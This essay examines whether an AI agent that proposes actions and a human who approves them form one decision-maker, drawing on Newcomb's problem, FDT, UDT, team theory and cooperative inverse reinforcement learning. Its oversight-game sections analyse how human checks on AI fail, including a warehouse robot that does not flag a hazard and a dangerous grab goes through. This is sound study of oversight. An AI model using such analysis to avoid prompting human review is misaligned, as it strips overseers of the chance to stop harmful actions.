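# Can an AI agent and its human approver share one decision theory?

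## An AI that proposes, a human who approves, and the theories of choice

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A decision theory is a rule that picks an option, given the chooser's beliefs, the chooser's values and some way of supposing that the chooser takes each option in turn. Philosophers and economists mostly wrote these rules for a single chooser. In many AI systems now, however, an AI agent (software that pursues a task through a series of its own steps) proposes an action, and a person accepts or rejects it before anything happens. Two decision procedures then determine the outcome, and it is an open question whether together they amount to one decision-maker with one decision theory. Few authors have written on exactly this question, but several older debates are relevant to it. In what follows, the AI is the proposer, the human is the approver,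 the pair is the composite, and the resulting action is the joint output.

A manufacturer that buys steel might have an AI agent trade offers with a supplier for a few days and return with a draft two-year contract that sets a fixed price and a penalty for late delivery. The purchasing manager reads the draft and decides whether to sign it. The negotiating half is already ordinary business. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators on more supplier deals than any human team could manage, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026).

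The human's signature adds a second decider. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no agent went back to its human for a sign-off. One participant ended up with the same snowboard he already owned, which an approver would presumably have caught. Anthropic added in a footnote that it does not think real deployments should work this way. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a technical standard for purchases by AI shopping agents, allows both arrangements. If the user is present, they see and approve the finished checkout, and a cryptographic hash ties the approval to it so that the agent cannot change the basket afterwards. If the user is absent, they approve a set of constraints beforehand and the agent closes the purchase with its own key.

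*A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) reviews an article by the legal scholar Deborah DeMott, who regards such software as an instrumentality that its user deploys, not as anyone's agent at common law. On that view, the software's ability to operate independently makes no legal difference. But its legal status doesn't settle whose beliefs and values a signed contract reflects, and a decision theory for the human and the AI together would have to describe those beliefs and values.

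### The joint output as a function

Write x for the situation: the supplier's last offer, the steel left in the warehouse, the company's instructions. The AI computes a proposal, A(x). The approver computes a response from the situation and the proposal together, and the joint output is

C(x) = H(x, A(x)).

H is the approver's rule, which determines the outcome for every situation and proposal. If the manager signs everything, H returns the proposal, and C is the same function as A. If she throws every draft away and writes her own contract, C does not depend on A. Most approvers fall somewhere in between. A and H may also be less separate than the notation suggests, because an AI that has worked with a manager for a year will have a fair idea of what she signs, and A then contains a rough copy of H as a forecast.

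Both parties read x, but they usually read different parts of it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models oversight when the AI knows how good its proposal is and the human knows what she values. In the worked example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a top shelf. Its sensors show that a shelf bracket is about to give way, so the grab has an expected value of −840 to the floor operator. With a sound bracket, the value would be +430. The operator cannot read the sensors and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she values the proposal at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it through. A request for her attention would therefore change nothing, so the robot makes none and the dangerous grab goes ahead. If both had understood a request as a sign of danger, the operator would have stopped the robot, and the pair would have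 been 96 better off on average, even after subtracting 100 for each request. Neither party made a mistake given what it knew, so the loss comes from how the two act together, which is one reason to analyze the pair as a unit.

Tong gives the AI and the human one shared reward and works out the joint policy that a coordinator would pick for them. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), whose interface Tong borrows, starts with a separate reward function for each player. It also lets the AI act without asking, in which case the human cannot override it. C(x) = H(x, A(x)) describes a stricter arrangement, in which every action has to pass the approver.

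### What follows a rejection

H is not fully specified until we know what happens after a "no". In the simplest arrangement, the status quo remains. Economists call this veto bargaining, and *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) gives as examples a Congress that sends bills to a President and a salesperson who makes offers to a customer. The proposer in the paper does not know which proposals the other side would veto, and may offer a menu instead of a single take-it-or-leave-it option, so the veto player can pick any item or refuse them all. An AI that returns with three draft contracts gives its manager the same choice, and her answer then conveys more than a yes or a no.

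A rejection can also trigger a specific default action. The old steel contract might renew automatically at last year's price, or the system might switch off. Overman and Bayati treat the switch-off as permanent, while Tong treats it as lasting one round and being worth zero.

The approver may also substitute her own choice. The manager strikes out the price, writes in another and sends the contract back. Overman and Bayati allow for this, since their overseer may keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. The replacement does not have to be clever. In one of their simulations, the human knew nothing of the goal and, when she stepped in, picked at random among the moves that did not lead into lava. The pair still learned to finish the task without any safety violations.

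These rules divide power between the AI and the approver very differently. With a fixed fallback d, the joint output is always either A(x) or d, so the approver can reject the AI's proposal but can't introduce one of her own. If she may substitute, C(x) can be any act open to her, and the AI's proposal serves as advice.

### Newcomb's problem and four theories of choice

Theories of choice disagree most sharply about cases where someone has predicted what the chooser will do. The AI may forecast the manager's answer before drafting a proposal, and the manager may know the AI's habits well enough to predict what it will propose. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an artificial agent whose programmers can tell with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them, and argue that even this imperfect prediction is enough to raise the problem. MacDermott,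 Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, expect AI systems to face it far more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect an AI's code.

The standard form of the puzzle is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both boxes. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the chooser would take only that box. She has since left, and the contents of the boxes can no longer change.

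Under causal decision theory (CDT), the chooser picks the act whose causal effects are best. Let p be the chance that the opaque box is full. One box is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 more. Her choice can't change p, so she takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she picks the act that would be the best news. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, compared with $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000 if she learned that she had taken two, so she takes one. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box, and so conflicts with CDT, whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

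Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate about Newcomb's problem have not produced a consensus. He sides with CDT and favors taking two boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the chooser's thoughts, and that a chooser who could not tell whether she was the original or the simulation would have a causal reason to take one box. If he is right, the correct choice depends on how the predictor works as well as how often it succeeds.

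EDT also has an awkward case. Suppose that a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining would be evidence that a person doesn't have the lesion, but it wouldn't change whether they have it. A follower of standard EDT abstains anyway, giving up a pleasure for no benefit, while a follower of CDT smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, wanted one rule under which a person takes one box and also smokes. A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and selects the output that is best across everything that depends on that function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither acts on the other, because both compute the same sum. They call this relation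 subjunctive dependence. An accurate predictor and the chooser are related in roughly the same way, so when she imagines taking both boxes she must also imagine that the opaque one is empty, and she takes one. The lesion does not depend on her decision function, so she smokes. A fixed function has only one output for a given input, but FDT requires the chooser to suppose that it had a different one, which is a logical counterfactual. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such suppositions and count this as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

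Updateless decision theory (UDT) is older and goes back to an online post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A follower of UDT chooses a policy, a full mapping from what it might observe to what it would do. It takes the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held before any observation, and then carries that policy out. Dai illustrates the idea with counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. An agent that has already seen heads can only lose by paying, so followers of CDT and EDT refuse. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, so a follower of UDT pays.

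Dai's first version of UDT chose each act separately, and he later found that such an agent could fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and picks $10 or $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other face picks differently. The early version might end up with only $10, while an agent that chooses its whole policy at once always gets $20. MacDermott and colleagues analyse FDT, a close relative of UDT, as the same refusal to update combined with a logical notion of causation. Both theories identify the agent with the algorithm it runs, which makes them the natural candidates for a composite of AI and human, because an algorithm can run partly on a machine and partly in a person.

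### What it means for the pair to have a decision theory

The claim that the composite has a decision theory can be a description of its behaviour. An observer might collect several thousand drafts, signatures and refusals and find that the joint outputs match what a follower of CDT would have done with certain beliefs and values, whether or not anyone intended the match. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, represents the theory an agent follows as another variable in a causal model, one that determines how the agent's picture of the world leads to an act. For the composite, a single such variable would have to summarise both the machine's way of choosing and the person's.

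The same words can also express a standard. A critic who says the composite should have refused the steel contract is judging the joint output by a theory, regardless of the process that produced it. Such a judgment requires a measure of success, and Sjölander complains that decision theorists often rank theories without defining one. He proposes comparing theories by what would happen if everyone in a population had to follow each one. For a composite, it is also unclear whose utility should count: the manager's, the company's, or the AI's, as defined by whatever goals it acquired in training.

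The claim may instead be that the makers designed the composite to follow a certain theory. Soares and Fallenstein have design in mind when they seek a formal account of the best decision, because they want the builders of AI systems to know what those systems should approximate. A company could in principle order an AI built to follow FDT, but the most it can do with a purchasing manager is write an approval procedure and train her in it.

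The description, the standard and the design can each involve a different theory, as extending Newcomb's problem from one chooser to a composite shows. The makers have built the AI to follow FDT, so it proposes to take the opaque box alone. The approver is a convinced causal theorist and rejects the proposal. If she may substitute her own choice, she takes both boxes, and the composite behaves exactly as a follower of CDT would, despite the AI's design. If a rejection means that the pair takes nothing, the outcome is worse than either option by the standard of every theory described above. A predictor who had studied only the AI would have filled the opaque box and been wrong. To be right 99% of the time, the predictor would have to predict C, which requires a model of the human as well as the AI.

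There are four main positions on whether an AI and its human approver can share one decision theory. The boldest is that whatever computes C is a decision-maker, so FDT and UDT apply to the composite as directly as they would to a single program. The simplest alternative is that there are two decision-makers, each with its own beliefs, values and way of choosing, and C is only the result of their interaction. Philosophers of group agency suggest a more demanding view, on which the pair is an agent only if its organisation lets it form beliefs and goals of its own and keep them consistent. On the fourth view, an analyst chooses where to draw the boundary of an agent to suit a purpose, so the same AI and manager may count as one decision-maker for a supplier forecasting their next contract and as two for an auditor trying to find out which of them got the last one wrong.

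## The view that the composite is one decision-maker

The boldest of the four positions follows almost directly from how FDT and UDT define an agent. C is a function, so a defender of this view can look for its best output, just as a follower of FDT looks for the best output of her own decision function. Neither Yudkowsky and Soares nor Dai discusses an AI with a human approver, so the argument extends their definitions.

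### The output of a decision function

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT as two versions of one calculation. The chooser has a probability distribution P, a graph G of what depends on what, and an observation x, and she wants the highest expected value of V:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax_a E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here argmax_a means "the option a that makes what follows largest". The do operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply it, the chooser sets one variable in the graph, recalculates everything downstream and leaves the rest as it was. A follower of CDT sets the variable for her physical act. A follower of FDT instead sets the variable for the output of her decision function, so any forecast based on that function changes along with her act. Her model of the world includes a variable for the calculation she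 is running, so FDT appears inside its own formula. A standard technique from computability theory makes this self-reference harmless. She needs to have the graph already, and Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general method for finding its non-causal links.

Those links are the subjunctive dependence between the two calculators, which can have different designs. If one might malfunction, the link is weaker but still exists, because someone who reads 7336 on the first can still be fairly sure what the second will show. Causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down the answer of a calculator in Paris would have written something else if the answer had been different. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not subjunctively dependent, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

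Two clerks could also split the sum. The first adds the last two digits of each number, 88 + 48 = 136, writes down 36 and carries 1. The second adds 62 + 10 + 1 = 73 and writes it in front. Neither clerk has added 6288 and 1048 alone, but together they have, and their answer of 7336 agrees with the calculators for the same reason that the calculators agree with each other. A defender of the composite would say that a proposal and a signature combine in the same way. On this view, A and H are two functions, and the pair computes a third, their composition, even if neither member could compute it alone.

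In Yudkowsky and Soares's best-known case of two people making one decision, a prisoner and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000. A follower of FDT cooperates because both prisoners run the same reasoning and so must reach the same conclusion. The AI and the manager do not run the same reasoning, since the AI drafts and the manager judges. *Towards a New Decision Theory* offers a better model for them. In it, Dai says the consequences of an algorithm's output include whatever happens in programs that call the algorithm as a subroutine. C calls both A and H, so Dai would let the AI treat C as one of the things its output affects. The defender goes further and treats C itself as the algorithm that chooses.

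### What a predictor has to model

Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the box according to the agent's decision, regardless of how the agent reaches it. The predictor would therefore treat C the same way whether one agent runs it alone or an AI drafts the decision and a human approves it.

A case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss, shows why this might matter in business. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. A traveller who follows CDT or EDT would keep the money once safe. The driver foresees this and leaves them behind.

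Suppose a supplier has the last steel of the quarter, which is worth $1,000,000 to the manufacturer. She'll ship it today only if she predicts that the manufacturer will later pay a $50,000 premium that no court would enforce, and her predictions are right 99% of the time. The manufacturer pays the premium only if the AI proposes it and the manager approves. Setting the variable for C to "pay" gives an expected value of 0.99 × $950,000 = $940,500, while setting it to "don't pay" gives 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

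Suppose the AI and the manager both follow FDT, but each considers only their own function. If the AI expects the manager to refuse the premium, proposing it leaves C at "don't pay", so the expected value is $10,000 whether or not the AI proposes it. If the manager expects the AI never to propose it, her willingness to approve makes no difference either. Neither has a reason to change, and the steel almost always goes to someone else. Both have applied FDT correctly, and the loss of $930,500 is visible only when someone evaluates C.

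I think this is the best reason to place the decision at C, though it has limits. The FDT formula uses a single P and a single V, so applying it to C requires that the two members agree on what is likely and what is worth having, or that someone has merged their views. It is also unclear which function a physical system implements, and what it means to suppose a different output of C when the change could have come from A, H or both.

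### From single outputs to whole policies

UDT has a similar formula. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out Dai's first version, UDT1, as follows. On receiving input X, the algorithm gives each possible output Y the score

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) U(E)

and returns the output with the highest score. E is a possible history of everything the agent cares about, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would happen if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

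UDT1 is the version that can fail to coordinate with itself, because choosing the best output for each input separately need not produce the best overall mapping from inputs to outputs. Dai's *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* (2010) gives a counterexample in which two copies of an agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if they match. The copy that sees 1 cannot work out the value of answering A without knowing what the other copy will answer, and the other copy has the same problem. A good enough M might break the deadlock, but then M would be solving the coordination problem that the decision theory was supposed to solve.

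His revised theory, UDT1.1, scores whole mappings. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) U(E),

picks the best one, f*, and only then looks at its input and returns f*(X). In Dai's game there are four mappings, and the two that send 1 and 2 to different letters are tied for best. Both copies run the same calculation with the same rule for breaking ties, so they settle on the same mapping and earn $20 between them. The formula for FDT above chooses single outputs, but Yudkowsky and Soares add in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies.

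The switch to policies matters a great deal for a composite because its two halves see different things. The AI has read the supplier's messages, and the manager has heard what the board wants. A policy for the composite has to be a pair of rules, one for what the AI drafts given what it might see, and one for how the manager responds to each draft given what she might know. The two never need to pool their information. But C cannot be just any mapping from situations to actions, because the manager's signature can depend on the supplier's messages only through the AI's draft.

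### A button game

Two players who want the same thing can still fail to get the best outcome. The online post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* and the discussion below it contain a simple example, here with an AI and a manager as the players. They are in separate rooms, and each has two buttons, numbered 1 and 2. If both press 1, each wins $100. If both press 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing.

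If the AI expects the manager to press 1, pressing 1 is worth $100 to it and pressing 2 is worth nothing. The same is true for the manager, so (1,1) is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. If the AI gives probability q to the manager pressing 1, button 1 is worth $100 × q and button 2 is worth $200 × (1 − q), so the AI presses 1 whenever q is above two thirds. Two players in the habit of pressing 1 could therefore keep doing so for years. But someone choosing for the pair would compare all four joint policies, worth $100, $0, $0 and $200, and choose (2,2).

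The post's author thinks that even UDT1 solves this game when both players run it. Both receive the same input, so each can prove that if every instance of the program presses 2, everyone wins $200. A commenter doubted that this is a guarantee, since it rests on an assumption about how the players' choices are correlated. The doubt is much stronger for an AI and a manager, because the manager isn't an instance of the AI's program, and a proof about that program doesn't show which button she will press.

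In a second game from the same discussion, the experimenter privately tells each player which button to press. Each wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. According to the author, UDT1 fails here because the payoff of pressing 1 when told 1 depends on the other player, who may have heard a different instruction. UDT1.1 evaluates the mapping "press what you're told" and gets $500. But two ordinary players choosing separately would also get $500 each, because obeying earns each of them more whatever the other does. The game therefore exposes a fault in UDT1 but doesn't support treating the players as one decision-maker.

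Now consider a version with slightly different payoffs, in which both players win $500 if both obey, $300 if both disobey, and nothing otherwise. The players now see different things, and mutual disobedience is stable because a player who starts obeying alone gets nothing instead of $300. Comparing whole joint policies still favors mutual obedience, which pays $500. Tong's warehouse robot and its operator were stuck in much the same way, since the robot never asked for attention and the operator would not have taken a request as a warning.

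The post's main claim is that if all players have the same utility function, then "everyone uses UDT" is a Nash equilibrium with the highest possible expected utility, so a player can adopt UDT on her own. That would suit an AI whose approver has never heard of UDT, because the other players need only be rational enough and have no incentive to cheat. A reader objected that the others may already have settled on something else, and an AI that presses 2 when its manager presses 1 wins nothing. The author accepted the weaker wording that a player is "justified in assuming" that the others use UDT, and admitted to being very unsure about the idea. The argument also does not extend to the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the outcomes differently.

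The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had studied this structure long before, in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They treated a team as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information and control different acts. The team's problem is to choose in advance the decision rules, one for each member, that together do best. Marschak and Radner distinguished this from a weaker condition, under which no single member could do better by changing only her own rule. The pair (1,1) meets only the weaker condition. Radner had shown in 1962 that the two conditions coincide when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' acts. This roughly means that the payoff has a single peak, whereas the payoff in the button game has two.

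Team theory supplies the mathematics of the joint policy but gives less support to the idea of a single agent. The team members in Marschak and Radner's theory are separate people, and they can follow the best joint policy whether or not they count as one decision-maker.

### A human and a robot with one reward

The closest thing to a theorem for the composite comes from AI research. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. Only the human observes θ at the start, but both players know how likely each value is. Both also see the state of the world and each other's actions.

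In general, finding the best pair of policies for two players with different information is extremely hard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single agent acting step by step in a world it can only partly see. The single agent here is an imaginary coordinator that sees only what both players can see. At each step, it gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. Since θ is the only private information, each of the coordinator's hidden states is a combination of a world state and a value of θ. For every pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same total reward.

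A rule for the human in this setting looks like a small version of UDT1.1. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a human and a robot cooking together, where only the human knows whether she wants a sandwich or tomato soup. The coordinator might have the human add bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and have the robot add bread in either case.

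Joint policies can require acts that would be mistakes for a person working alone. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. In the best joint policy she makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the total rises from 46.92 to 51.

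The assumptions behind the reduction are strong:

- The human and the robot have exactly the same payoff.
- They start from the same probabilities.
- Only the human has private information, and it consists of θ alone.
- The two can coordinate perfectly before she learns θ.

Our purchasing pair violates the third assumption, because the AI has read messages that the manager hasn't. Tong's coordinator allows for private information on both sides, but still requires a shared reward. It is harder to tell whether a real AI and its approver share a payoff, because we can't assume that training gave the AI the manager's goals.

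Malik and colleagues point out that the robot's policy from the reduction is optimal only if the human always picks the best action, and they show how to relax this assumption. In their version, she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with a degree of randomness that the planner knows. This is far more realistic, but the planner now optimizes only the robot's behaviour and predicts the human's, which makes the two look less like one decision-maker.

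### Who works out the joint policy

An obvious objection is that neither the AI nor the manager computes C or compares it with alternatives. The AI writes a draft, the manager reads it between meetings, and neither has listed the possible joint policies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise a version of this objection against their own result. The reduction assumes that someone can program both players to follow a coordinated policy. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", although it might help train humans to be better teachers.

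A defender can reply that someone outside the pair could do the calculation in advance. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposes that an AI should return whatever its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have entered for that input in a giant lookup table. An approval procedure is a small table of this kind. The company might require the AI to attach a credit report whenever a supplier's rating has fallen, and require the manager to refuse any draft with a report attached unless the warehouse holds less than two weeks of steel. Whoever wrote the procedure has already weighed the combinations, so the AI and the manager, like the two clerks, only have to look up their own lines.

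When the players really do share a payoff, such an agreement is also self-enforcing. Neither player can gain by departing from the best joint policy while the other keeps to it, because any gain would mean that a better joint policy existed. In the button game, a minute of conversation beforehand is enough to raise the pair's payoff from $100 to $200.

Sometimes the AI can work this out by itself. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes, and only the human knows which. After two blocks, placing the next one at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while the side and the top are equally good for the other shape. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone learns too little from her move. If it initially gives her shape probability b, a side placement can raise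 that to at most 2b / (1 + b). Starting from 0.3, the probability reaches 0.46, and the robot finishes the wrong shape whatever she does.

Lazarski and Fisac's robot reasons a few steps further. It simulates a human who works alone, then a robot that interprets her moves as if she were working alone, then a human who anticipates that robot and chooses her moves to guide it. It responds to this last human. A side placement now identifies her shape, and she gets what she wants. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one such round of reasoning yields the best joint strategy for a certain class of tasks. If the human and the robot both knew the goal from the start, the problem would have a single player, which they call a centralized "hive mind".

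These methods scale poorly. In the cooking example, each player has four options: one of three ingredients, or nothing. With two recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 joint moves at every step, and with ten recipes it has more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoid most of this search by computing the human's best response directly. Lazarski and Fisac restrict themselves to tasks in which one move can reveal the goal, because other tasks usually can't be solved exactly. A company's approval procedure will cover far fewer situations than its purchasing department meets in a year.

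The reply also changes the view, because a UDT1.1 agent finds f* itself, whereas a composite with a written procedure only carries out an f* that someone else found. Defenders can say that this is true of most software, and that FDT and UDT identify an agent with the function it runs, whoever wrote it. That seems right for the cases the procedure covers. But suppose the supplier offers a stake in her company instead of a discount, which the procedure doesn't cover. A UDT1.1 agent would already have a response to the offer, because it chose one for every possible input. The AI and the manager would have to improvise, each guessing what the other will do, and they could easily press different buttons.

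## The view that there are two decision-makers

The second position starts from the fact that when an AI and a manager each try to guess what the other will do with an unexpected offer, both are deliberating, but neither is deliberating for the pair. A decision theory is advice on what to choose, which is useful only to someone weighing options. The AI weighs one draft against another and the manager weighs signing against refusing, but nobody weighs the possible outputs of C.

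On this view, the AI should treat the manager as part of the world it acts in, much as it treats the price of steel, and she should treat the AI the same way. Their interaction is then a subject for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Who asks which output is best

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up FDT as a question: "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" The word "this" matters for a pair. A prisoner who faces her twin compares the two ways her current reasoning could end and reaches the better one. Her thinking about the function is itself a run of the function. The AI can ask the question about A in this way, because it computes A by comparing drafts, and the manager can ask it about H. Neither can ask it in the same way about C, because each one's reasoning produces only part of what C requires.

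The two clerks who split a sum don't have this problem, because they can add the numbers without asking whether 7336 is a good answer. Under FDT, some process has to compare outputs to make a choice.

The AI and the manager each complete their own comparison, over different options and perhaps with different aims. Someone who sees the pair as one decision-maker could object that no single neuron in a person compares the options either, but a person's neurons contribute to one comparison. The objection would be stronger if the AI and the manager discussed a contract until they agreed.

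Soares, in *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, gives another reason to doubt that FDT favours the composite. He distinguishes a person from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her. A predictor might know that she will take one box without knowing what she would draw if asked for a picture. He applies this to a stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. Both players recognise the game and do the same short calculation. According to Soares, that calculation controls both players' actions, but neither player controls the other. If they instead had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, the shared calculation wouldn't be enough to make their pictures match.

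The AI and the manager may both check whether a price is below last year's. A follower of FDT would treat that check as one calculation with one output, but it is only part of A and part of H, while C also includes everything the two do differently. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) hold that a prisoner controls her twin's algorithm as well as her own because the two algorithms are the same, but that reason doesn't apply to A and H, which are different algorithms.

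The steel that went to another buyer seemed to count against two decision-makers, since the AI and the manager had both applied FDT correctly and still lost $930,500. But they were stuck only because each was certain of the other. Let r be the probability, by the AI's estimate, that the manager would approve the premium. Proposing it is then worth

r × $940,500 + (1 − r) × $10,000 = $10,000 + r × $930,500,

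while not proposing it is worth $10,000. Even if each proposal used up $500 of the manager's time, the AI should make it whenever r is above about 0.05%. The manager can reason similarly about the chance that the AI will propose. Two followers of FDT who are slightly unsure of each other will therefore usually get the steel, and nobody has to evaluate C.

The button game is harder to escape, because a little doubt won't break a habit of pressing 1.

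### Where decision theory ends

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a single account of rational choice for both decision theory and game theory. The button game comes from an online post whose author supports UDT but disagrees with that aim. In the discussion below the post, the author says that reducing game theory to decision theory is like going back from Einstein to Newton, and tries instead to mark the border between the two fields.

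On this account, decision theory covers games with a shared payoff but not the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who wants to cooperate safely in the dilemma must first establish that the other won't cheat. Under UDT, that means proving detailed theorems about the other player's mind, which the author considers impossible in real life.

A commenter was more hopeful about cooperative oracles, hypothetical devices that give each player predictions of how the others are likely to act and steer everyone towards one of the better equilibria. The author replied that an oracle could improve on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma only by steering the players towards outcomes it selects, which amounts to imposing a solution from above. The author expected such games to have many rival solutions and no single best one, which the commenter also thought quite possible.

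A small conflict between the AI and the manager shows why there may be no unique solution. Suppose contract X is worth 10 to the AI, judged by whatever goals it acquired in training, and 4 to the manager. Contract Y is worth 6 to the AI and 8 to the manager, and having no contract is worth 0 to both. The AI may submit one draft, which the manager can only sign or refuse.

If the approver will sign any contract that is better for her than none, the AI drafts X. If she follows FDT and the AI forecasts her well, she can reason that a rule of refusing X would lead the AI to draft Y, so she adopts that rule. But if the AI also follows FDT and she can forecast its drafts, it can reason that a rule of always drafting X would lead her to sign X. Each does better if the other adapts, but if neither does, they get nothing. Their combined payoff doesn't favor either contract, since it is 14 for both.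 Under FDT, each considers what depends on their own decision function, but the theory doesn't settle which function should adapt to the other.

The case for two decision-makers is strongest when the AI and the manager want different things. When they share a payoff, their problem falls within decision theory by the author's border, but that doesn't by itself make them one agent, as with Marschak and Radner's teams.

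### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

The argument so far assumes that A, H and C are definite functions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) doubts that there is any objective fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. An ordinary calculator might show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, while a foreign one shows −7336. The foreign calculator may compute the negative of the sum, or people in that country may write positive numbers with a minus sign, in which case both calculators compute the same sum.

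MacAskill thinks that the physical facts about the two machines don't settle the matter, because their physical processes can be interpreted in several ways. If the same is true of a predictor's simulation in Newcomb's problem, a follower of FDT should take one box on one interpretation and two on another. He adds that most accounts of computation allow a process to run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the structure of the chooser's algorithm, supposing that the algorithm had a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different.

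The objection is stronger for a composite. The AI's makers can copy and inspect its program, but the manager has no source code. An observer has to infer her rule H from what she has signed and refused, and many rules fit that record but would give different answers to the next unusual offer.

There is also more than one way to divide the pair into functions. Suppose the AI drafts a price of $700 a tonne and the manager changes it to $740, because she always adds $40 for freight. On one description, the AI chose $700 and she raised it, so A and C are different functions and nobody deliberates about C. On another, the AI chose $740 in a notation that leaves out freight, and she only wrote out the full figure. A and C are then the same function, and the AI deliberates about it whenever it prepares a draft.

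MacAskill's objection thus also weakens the argument from deliberation, at least when that argument relies on FDT's wording. Someone who believes there are two decision-makers and prefers CDT can avoid the problem, because she asks what her own act would cause and needn't know which algorithm she runs.

Several defenders of FDT answered in the comments below MacAskill's essay. One wrote that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that their outputs match one to one, and that the problem picks out the relevant reading. For example, a simulation that answers "une boite" has taken one box. This reply is good for Newcomb's problem, and it also works for the joint output, because the supplier cares whether the manufacturer will pay, not how the decision is written down. But it doesn't show how to divide C between the AI and the manager, since the supplier gets the same money however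 C is divided.

Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, went further and agreed that the number of algorithms a process seems to run at once is a major obstacle for any account of computation. But he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms suffer. He also suggested that logical counterfactuals may be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. That might be acceptable for a single chooser, but the AI and the manager could then hold different views about what depends on C, with no further fact to decide between them.

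The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) that identifying the algorithms wouldn't be enough. A follower of FDT must also know how one algorithm would have differed if another had, and there seems to be no answer unless one exactly simulates the other. Correlation can't supply the answer, because people who relied on it would give up smoking in the lesion case. The AI's forecast of its manager is at best a rough copy of H, so the objection applies to her. When she imagines refusing a draft, it is unclear whether she should also imagine that the AI had forecast the refusal.

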